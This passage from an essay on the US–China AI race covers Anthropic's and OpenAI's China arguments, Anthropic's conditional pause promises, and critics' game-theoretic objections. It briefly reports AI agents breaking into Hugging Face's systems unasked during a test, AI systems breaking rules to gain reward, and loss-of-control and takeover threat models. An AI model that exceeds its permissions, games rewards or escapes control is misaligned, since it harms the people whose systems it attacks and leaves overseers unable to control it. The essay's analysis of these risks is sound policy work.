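The third step is the weakest. Companies copy each other because they compete for the same staff and customers, and a government can turn good practice into law for all of them. Amodei acknowledged in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that rival countries are different. He could imagine laws that restrained companies in the United States and its allies, but found it hard to imagine two rival countries slowing down much. He thought they might agree on something narrow, such as the danger of AI acting on its own against human interests,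 if the evidence became strong enough.

The conclusions also differ. A race to the top is supposed to make competitors better, whereas the entente strategy relies on weakening a competitor by denying it chips. Accepting the first argument doesn't commit anyone to the second, but it probably makes the second easier to accept, because people who joined an AI company to keep somebody worse from winning already accept that part of the case for the entente strategy.

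### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI was citing a Chinese threat well before most safety researchers took an interest in chip controls. Altman reportedly raised it in a pitch to intelligence officials in 2017, and he wrote about the same rivalry in *The Washington Post* in 2024.

In 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright rules on training data. People like Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead so that the US could use some of it to work on safety. None of OpenAI's proposals would do that, though all of them would help OpenAI.

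AI companies and their investors also used the China argument to oppose safety rules. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release. The campaign's website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that it said would help China. Commercial interest explains most of this well. It is less clear that these efforts persuaded people whose main concern was safety, since the SB 1047 campaign opposed the kind of rule that many of them wanted.

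### What Anthropic did about China

Anthropic both argued for the entente strategy and acted on it. Amodei's October 2024 essay called for democracies to gain military superiority through AI. The next month, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

Anthropic already barred users in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it began refusing any company, anywhere, that was majority-owned by entities based in a restricted region. That month it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's account, the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. The attack gave the company a good reason to worry about China, but it also showed that an American lead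 in AI does not stop China from using American AI.

Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, described both events to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December. Tarun Chhabra had helped push the 2022 chip controls through the Biden White House. By the time he testified he was Anthropic's head of national security and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. He criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly to preserve America's lead, and called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He asked Congress and the administration to:

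- keep strict controls on chips, including the H200, which Trump agreed to license for sale to China later that month;
- close gaps in American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment;
- consider barring Chinese-headquartered companies from all leading American models, as Anthropic had done with its own;
- develop voluntary standards for trustworthy AI with allied countries.

Chhabra wanted the United States to have "as large of a lead as possible" and did not suggest using any of it to slow down. He raised misalignment mainly as a problem with Chinese models and the companies that make them. For safety, he proposed that developers test models before release and publish the results. He also expected a commercial benefit, because allied countries would then prefer American AI. The proposal might also give Chinese companies that wanted to sell in those countries a reason to publish their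 tests, which is the closest thing in his testimony to a race to the top between countries.

Anthropic did not give the American government everything it wanted. Its policies ruled out using Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal operations. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei to relax them by the end of the week, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The restrictions are consistent with Amodei's fear that someone could use AI to seize power inside a democracy. A company that cared only about winning defence contracts would have had little reason to let the dispute get that far.

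### A pause that depends on a lead

On the same day, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, regardless of what anyone else did.

The new one does. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when it does promise to delay. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which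 at first meant roughly those that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good as theirs |
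| A careless competitor has such a model, or soon will | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not state the last case, but it follows from the other two. Anthropic promises the most when it is far ahead and nothing when a careless rival is level with it. This is close to how the leader behaves in the 2013 race model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic is six months ahead, needs five months to show that its model is safe, and considers a lead of three months or less insignificant. If it stops, its competitor catches up by a month every month. After three months, Anthropic's lead is down to three months, so the promise lapses with two months of safety work still to do.

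Anthropic's promise to pause depends on its lead over all competitors, including American ones. Even if the United States were two years ahead of China, Anthropic would have no obligation to pause while another American company was close behind. This is a problem for the argument for a democratic lead. Amodei had suggested that a country could use part of its lead to work on safety, but his own company does not promise to do so alone, so something would have to bind all American companies at once.

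Anthropic's promise to pause development of a dangerous model can lapse as soon as the company believes it has lost its lead, even if no competitor has released a comparable model. News reports simplified this. The Indian Express, for example, wrote that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The company can still choose to pause after the promise lapses, and in April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that sentence.

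Anthropic also had practical reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and one company might not be able to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. RAND had reported that the highest level of security against theft, enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to pause indefinitely if it couldn't put a required safeguard in place.

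According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the main justification for the new policy was the fear that less responsible developers would take the lead. Critics thought Anthropic should have foreseen this. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued Anthropic could have included the condition from the start. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credited the company with admitting the change openly, but said people had relied on the old promises and breaking them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He also reported that Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made those promises, had argued for dropping them. If competitors copied the 2023 policy, they may copy this one too,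 and the race to the top would then spread a weaker promise.

### Interest or conviction?

Some of the people who say that commercial interest drives talk of a race with China have ties of their own, so their interests need checking too. An article in Transformer makes the charge at length. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's writer is a resident journalist. Coefficient Giving once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, as Transformer discloses. These ties might have made the article gentler on Anthropic, since it offers financial motives for Altman and Aschenbrenner but none for Amodei. Yet it also names CSET and RAND, which had the same funder, among the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The writer's co-authors on the paper behind the article include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has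 warned against race rhetoric since 2018.

There is evidence for the charge. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Chhabra asked Congress to consider barring Chinese-owned companies from all leading American models. Under such a ban, OpenAI and Google would lose the kind of customers that Anthropic had already given up. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after he published *Situational Awareness*, which called for a trillion-dollar expansion of compute and energy. The fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He therefore stands to gain if others believe his forecast, but the fund is little evidence of whether he believes it himself, since someone who did would invest in the same things.

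Other companies lobbied against the chip controls. Nvidia called them "misguided". A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed strengthening them, although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. This is evidence against the idea that the whole industry promoted fear of China to get the controls. But Anthropic may still have acted out of self-interest, because Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic sells models, so each asked for the policy that suited its business.

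Decisions that cost Anthropic money are better evidence of conviction. Chhabra said that refusing Chinese-owned customers put national security ahead of "near-term profit". Anthropic's limits on military use brought it into conflict with a powerful customer. In November 2026, days after its shares began trading, the company delayed training its next model by six weeks. Each decision may also have benefited the company, since a reputation for caution attracts staff and customers, as Amodei's account of recruitment shows. Still, a company interested only in profit would probably not have turned away customers whom its competitors would accept.

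The timing also suggests that the companies did not invent the case for controls. People at CSET were making it in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and Chhabra had worked on the policy in government before he joined a company that benefits from it. Anthropic added money, a famous chief executive and jobs for people who already held these views. It could therefore make the case for a lead much more prominent without converting many opponents of racing.

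Anthropic may also have talked about China partly because policymakers in Washington would listen. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that attaching the word China to anything gets it done there. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic complained that discussions of safety had gained little traction in the federal government, and said it wanted a conversation grounded in evidence, national security, competitiveness and public trust. Its testimony to the Senate fits that approach. If Anthropic did emphasize China partly to get a hearing, its statements to politicians may overstate how much its leaders worry about China compared with misalignment.

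## What do critics inside the field say against racing?

Some critics' first objection is that the race may be smaller than the talk about it suggests, if AI companies talk about China partly because Washington listens. Others accept that a race is possible but argue that nobody could win it, or that trying to win would create the dangers that make people want to race. These arguments sometimes conflict, since some count against a close race and others against the wide lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted.

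### Is China racing?

In 2025 the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found evidence against the idea that countries were racing to AGI. They say a country is racing if its decisions about advanced AI mainly serve the aim of getting there first, so a country can want very good AI without racing. A racing country would avoid rules that slowed its own companies and would try to slow its rivals. We should also expect heavy government spending on the best systems and tight limits on who may see them. Instead, governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the best models.

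Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned against race rhetoric with Stephen Cave in 2018, made the fullest case against the idea that China is racing to AGI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found that neither public statements nor public evidence about investment supported it. He called the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that AI still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

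China's official priorities fit this reading. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines for its AI+ Initiative set targets for how widely the economy and government should use AI, not for reaching AGI. Chinese interest in safety has also grown. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in 2024 that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly. In December 2025 *Nature* reported on a Chinese plan to lead the world on AI regulation, which suggests that the government does not see every rule as a handicap.

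Chinese companies are better evidence for those who believe in a race. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Wu's plan as a reason for the United States not to stop alone. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. If Anthropic is right that the best Chinese models are only months behind, China doesn't need a national sprint to stay within reach of AGI.

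The critics are probably right that Beijing was not running a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the government could still take control of AGI after a Chinese company built it. Public evidence also can't rule out a secret programme, though one large enough to overtake American companies would need chips, power and researchers on a scale that is hard to hide.

If China isn't racing, the United States has little reason to hurry. But it would also be easier for the United States to stay well ahead without cutting corners. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against speeding up than against having a lead.

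### Could the winner control what it built?

Max Tegmark's objection applies even if China is racing. He made it in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, replying to the entente strategy Amodei described that same month. Tegmark called the contest a "suicide race", which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. His reason is that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

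Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He didn't accept that companies might be keeping such plans secret to stay ahead of competitors. A company that loses the race would still want the winner's AGI to be under control, so it has every reason to share its plan. This argument is strong for methods that only make AI safer, but weaker for methods that also make AI more useful, because sharing those would help a competitor win.

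Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that superintelligence could escape control, and they argue that a lead gives time to prevent it. But Tegmark thinks AGI could be worth waiting another couple of decades for, and if safety research needs that long, a two-year lead is nearly useless.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of this research consists of tests that show developers when a model is dangerous, and the results help little if the race keeps developers from stopping. Researchers also get less time with each model. If racing cuts the time between model generations from 12 months to 6, they have half as long to study each one.

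Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that alignment research may depend on having more powerful models to study, but alignment would remove only one of the five dangers they describe. The other four are that a small group could misuse an obedient AI, that a country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, that many smaller disruptions could together bring society down, and that people could hand over decisions to AI until they no longer had any real say. Preventing these takes laws, negotiations and changes in habits, which better models can't produce on demand. A country with a wide lead would have more time for these measures too, provided it slowed down.

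Tegmark's alternative is to build only what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and AGI would have to wait until someone showed that it met them. The standards would be numerical, and for comparison Tegmark points out that jet engines have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, without a treaty, and then to press other countries to do the same.

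The plan avoids the problem of trust, but it depends on telling a tool from something that nobody can control, which is getting harder. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. They cite investigations by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI presumably thought of those agents as tools. Other countries would also have to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

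One reader of *The Hopium Wars* thought the main disagreement was about whether losing control of AI is a bigger danger than permanent authoritarianism. The reader put Amodei's estimate of a catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that he thought permanent authoritarianism was 50–75% likely if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone who held both beliefs could agree with Tegmark that a race makes losing control of AI more likely, and still think the race worth running.

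### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant two assumptions of people who want to race, that the first country with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is too dangerous, because a country would have to avoid war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy to win.

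War comes first because a Chinese government that understood superintelligence would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid this:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China isn't racing to build it, and the United States has no reason to race either.
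- The project stays secret. They think this is very unlikely, because such a project needs so much energy, equipment and staff.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race must be close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

The United States would therefore face an attack if it was far ahead, and would have to cut corners on safety if it wasn't. Similarly, if China can steal the American models through spying, the lead disappears, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

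Critics also argue that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose control of it. Superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. But very fast improvement would also leave the least time to find ways of controlling AI, and losing control would be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat the world's armies.

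The last barrier is that the company, official or agency that controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Amodei has warned about this danger too. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance, provided the United States remains a liberal democracy. They doubt that it would, because a race would force the project to be quick and secret, with little public oversight.

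The argument about war is less convincing if governments take superintelligence seriously enough to subsidise chipmakers but not seriously enough to bomb another nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

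The warning that China might start a war to prevent superintelligence is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race is imaginary. If China isn't racing because its leaders doubt that superintelligence is coming, they won't start a war to prevent it. Critics who make both arguments must expect Chinese leaders to change their minds late, when the danger becomes obvious. That is plausible, and Aschenbrenner also expected strong incentives for a first strike near the end of the race.

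Rendall and colleagues describe other ways a war could start that don't depend on anyone expecting world domination. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some countries might let AI help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could go to war, each believing it would probably win. One side might not know that hackers had disabled some of its defences. Such mistakes seem most likely when the two countries are nearly level, because a small difference is much easier to misjudge than a large one.

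### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the related argument that a bid to dominate the world with AI would provoke sabotage. Rivals could secretly interfere with the project, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strike its data centres. Since each country could do this to the others, none could expect to reach superintelligence alone. They thought relying on the threat of sabotage would cost a government much less than racing and be less likely to fail. Schmidt had earlier chaired the 2021 commission that wanted a large American lead in microelectronics.

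Hendrycks and colleagues also feared that, without such a threat, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They compared this to the Cold War, when some people said it was better to be dead than Red.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat of sabotage might gain some time, but they doubt it would last. Developers keep finding ways to train models with fewer chips and across several sites, so saboteurs may eventually have no large target. The leading projects will also get better at keeping out spies and hackers, perhaps with help from AI that fixes their software. Missiles might then be the only threat left, and a government could fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. The arrangement also fails if one government doesn't understand it. Countries trying to hold each other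 back may also want AI that is good at fighting for power, which could make the AI harder to control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't conclude that threatening sabotage is a bad idea, because a race could also end in nuclear war and they can't tell whether the threats or the race would be riskier. Their doubts about sabotage only partly support the argument for seeking a lead. If sabotage is difficult, a leader is more likely to succeed, but it would have to rely on its nuclear weapons to protect its data centres when its rival had most to fear.

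A rival could also catch up by stealing the leader's models. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three of RAND's five security levels, well below what it would take to stop a determined state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer that a very large lead would be hard to keep. But a thief with far fewer chips would still be at a disadvantage, because it could run fewer copies of the stolen model and would be slower to improve it.

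### Do the payoffs favour racing?

People who think a race is inevitable often compare it to the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this view rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who that is, and some other country is racing or likely to. They accept all four at first, then question the second and the fourth, and change the payoffs as they go:

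| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | How sure must a country be that its rival will hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Racing is always better |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Racing is always better |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Certain, and then it's a tie |
| Counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | At least 33% |

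The last column is calculated from the payoffs. In the bottom row, a country that is 33% sure its rival will hold back has an expected payoff of about 1.67 whether it races or holds back.

The second row is a problem for critics. A race between two countries has become more dangerous, but each still does better by racing because holding back alone is worse. A smaller prize for racing alone and a larger gain from cooperation would change that choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the prize is smaller because a small lead might not be decisive, and a country might need to be 15 steps ahead rather than one. They argue that the gain from cooperation is larger because countries could work together on safety and would be less likely to go to war.

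Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that others could reasonably dispute the judgements behind that order. Someone who thinks racing alone would be worth 6 is back in the prisoner's dilemma. But they could also have made their case stronger. If AGI wouldn't give a rival world domination, holding back alone should be worth more than 0. If it were worth 1, holding back would be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did.

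Katzke and Futerman reach a similar result even though they assume that superintelligence would be decisive. They value mutual restraint at 10 and racing alone at only 2, because even the winner faces so much danger. With those numbers, a country needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does but has trouble being confident that it will.

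They also show why a government that cares only about its own survival might still race. Suppose such a government in the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it would choose to build. But if an agreement cut the 20% to below 10%, it would choose not to.

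Both papers treat countries as single decision-makers. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, so the governing party may prefer policies that help it soon over ones that make the country safer later. A president who would be blamed for falling behind China but get little credit for avoiding a catastrophe could find racing more attractive than it is under either paper's payoffs.

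### Can talk of a race start one?

The payoffs also depend on what each country expects of the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, because they think no country is in that position. A country that races makes its rival more likely to race, so the belief that a race is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues agree that China might feel compelled to race if people come to believe it is already racing.

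Some critics blame particular people for spreading that idea. The journalist Garrison Lovely published *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race* in November 2024, the month the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the EA Forum, traces the belief that America must win at all costs to the top American AI companies and says the Trump administration has now embraced it. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. They accept that some people who spread the story of a race believe it.

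It is hard to tell how much talk of a race affects Beijing. China announced its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, well before most Americans were calling for a race to AGI. Its leaders can see chip controls and military contracts, which probably matter more to them than essays do. The Chinese conference participant who said that America's AI Action Plan made it harder to argue for safety was reacting to an official policy, not to a researcher's writing. And if a rival is racing, keeping quiet about it would only delay the response.

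Critics of racing may also spread ideas that encourage it. Katzke and Futerman's argument begins by granting that superintelligence would be decisive, and a Chinese official could remember only that part. Brian Tomasik worried about the same thing in 2013. But saying that AGI would be dangerous for whoever builds it gives both governments a reason to be careful, unlike saying that China is about to win. The evidence for the second claim is much thinner, so people can stop making it without hiding anything.

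### Cooperation first, with a lead in reserve

Someone who accepts most of these objections can still want the United States to stay ahead. A middle position is for governments to seek an agreement first and keep the entente strategy as a fallback in case China refuses to cooperate or cheats.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't endorse this position, but their final payoffs imply it. Under those payoffs, a country should hold back if it is at least 33% sure that its rival will do the same, and otherwise race. Racing as a fallback makes sense if a mutual race is worth 1, because holding back alone is worth 0. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If a mutual race is worth −1, a country should hold back even when it is certain that its rival won't. This is why people who are very pessimistic about alignment reject the middle position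 along with the entente strategy.

Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the broader American aim of staying ahead of China in technology, and say that a country can pursue the broader aim without the race. The United States could then keep its chip industry and its research strong while holding back from building superintelligence, the project most likely to alarm China.

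Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. They think sharing might work even if broader agreements fail. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would also signal that a country wants to cooperate. As a first step, Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international discussions of AI safety.

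However, preparing a fallback can make cooperation harder. Beijing cannot tell from a ban on chip sales to China whether Washington intends it as insurance or as a step towards dominance. A country that keeps the means to race gives its rival a reason to doubt that it will hold back. Katzke and Futerman suggest that each side could publicly promise to hold back if the other does. They admit that a public statement is a relatively weak commitment, because a government that broke it would lose little more than its reputation.

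The fallback also needs a deadline. A government that waits too long to give up on talks may find its rival has already caught up, while one that gives up after a few months was never putting cooperation first. Chip controls are easier to combine with talks than a crash programme to build AGI, because a government can ease the controls in return for concessions but can't give back the time that safety researchers lose when AI advances faster.

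If China offered a fair and verifiable deal while the American lead was still small, someone who wanted cooperation first would accept it. Supporters of the entente strategy would be tempted to wait for a wider lead. Waiting might produce better terms, but China might not make the offer again.

### Wide leads and close races

Objections about cutting corners are strongest when the race is close. The formulas in the paper by Roussel and colleagues show how much the gap matters. Suppose that victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −2, and that a country which races has a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. On the scale that measures the gap, racing instead of pausing is worth an extra 0.15. With a little luck included in who wins (an uncertainty of 0.1 in their model), the countries behave like this:

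| Gap between the countries | What they do | Laggard's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | 50% | 0% or 15% |
| 0.1 | Both race | 27% | 15% |
| 0.2 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 38% | 6% |
| 0.4 | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 8% | 1% |

A wide lead lets the leader pause, as its supporters hope, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 1%. A small lead is worse than no lead, because two level countries might agree to stop, while a country that is slightly behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking. In the third row, the leader accepts a 38% chance of defeat in order to be careful, which a real government might not do.

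If a catastrophe is worth −5 instead of −2, both countries pause at all three gaps above zero. Convincing them that the danger is real could therefore help more than widening the gap.

But the model leaves out most of what critics say about wide leads. In the model, the laggard can't attack the leader or steal its AI, and nobody in the leading country can use AI to seize power. These dangers grow as the lead widens, so the arguments of Katzke and Futerman and of Hendrycks and colleagues are strongest against the wide lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted. Tegmark's objection counts against a lead of any size if alignment takes decades, and much less if it takes months.

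A country also has to get from a small lead to a wide one. Anthropic hopes for a wide lead by 2028, but until then the race would stay fairly close and American companies would be under pressure to cut corners. Export controls could widen the lead without adding to that pressure, but only while China can't get around them.

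## Can democracies slow down and keep their lead?

A country that takes precautions gives up some of its lead, and opponents of AI safety rules often say that the United States can't risk that. Scott Alexander tried to estimate the loss in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from an estimate that the United States had 10 times as much compute as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years.

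The main bills of that year, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would make the largest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spent roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company doing the same work, at most a thousandth of the $25–75 billion cost of training a model like GPT-6. People who had worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be staff, complexity and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs instead. He added another 1% for the outside audits and location-reporting chips he expected campaigners to ask for next.

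An extra cost of 2% would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8. If the tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and each doubling of compute accounts for an equal share of that time, the loss would be three to six days. Even if Alexander's 2% figure were ten times too low, the loss would be one to two months. Letting China buy advanced American chips, which some opponents of safety rules supported, would cut the advantage to about twofold by the estimate he cites, a loss of 8 to 17 months.

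A deliberate slowdown is a much larger demand than a 2% rise in costs. A company can pay the extra 2% and finish training on the same day, but a six-month wait delays it by six months however much it spends, and its foreign rivals can use the time. Alexander accepted that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially might endanger the lead once China had solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. The head of a leading company called for a slowdown in 2026, while China was still short of chips.

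### From an open letter to an essay

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. In August OpenAI announced it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. No law or agreement required either company to do so.

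On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had 170 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. These posts make it harder to argue that company leaders talk about extinction only to advertise their products, though they don't show how large the risk is.

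Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" three days after Coxon resigned. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building the next models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, because agents that were just as misaligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

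- Embedded evaluators. Outside testers such as METR work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did.
- Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

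The call for democratic coordination addresses a gap in Anthropic's own policy, since its conditional promise to pause does not restrain its American competitors. But competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei asked for a waiver. In October, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quoted him as saying that regulating all the leading American companies would be the most effective method, since it would include the unwilling ones.

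Amodei thought that the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He argued that researchers can now see what goes wrong in today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would be very valuable. This is a good argument about research but a weaker one about politics, because governments could have used extra time in 2023 to negotiate and to build ways of checking on each other, whatever the models could do. Amodei himself lists more time for public debate as a benefit of pacing now.

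The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei still opposed any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he called for better protection against model theft and distillation. He also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them, and to stop chip smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

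### How much time can a lead buy?

Suppose the United States slows down and China carries on at its old speed. The slowdown then buys time only until China reaches the dangerous level of capability itself, so it can never buy more time than the length of the lead. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". In November Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Set against the year or two that he hoped to gain, the sums look like this:

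| American lead | American slowdown | Time before anyone reaches the dangerous level grows by | Who is ahead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | China, by 6 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Nobody |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | China, by 12 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 months | United States, by 12 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | Nobody |

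With America's 2026 lead, democracies that slowed down alone could gain a year at best, and that would use up the whole lead. To gain a year and still be ahead, they would need a lead longer than 12 months. Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Without a longer lead, China would have to slow down too. This is why Amodei asked for both tighter chip controls and talks with Beijing.

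By September 2026 he no longer thought the United States had to get far ahead before it could start slowing down. In February 2025 he had suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months, a quarter of its lead, on safety. In September 2026 the lead was at most one year, and he hoped for one to two years of extra time.

### Does China slow down when America does?

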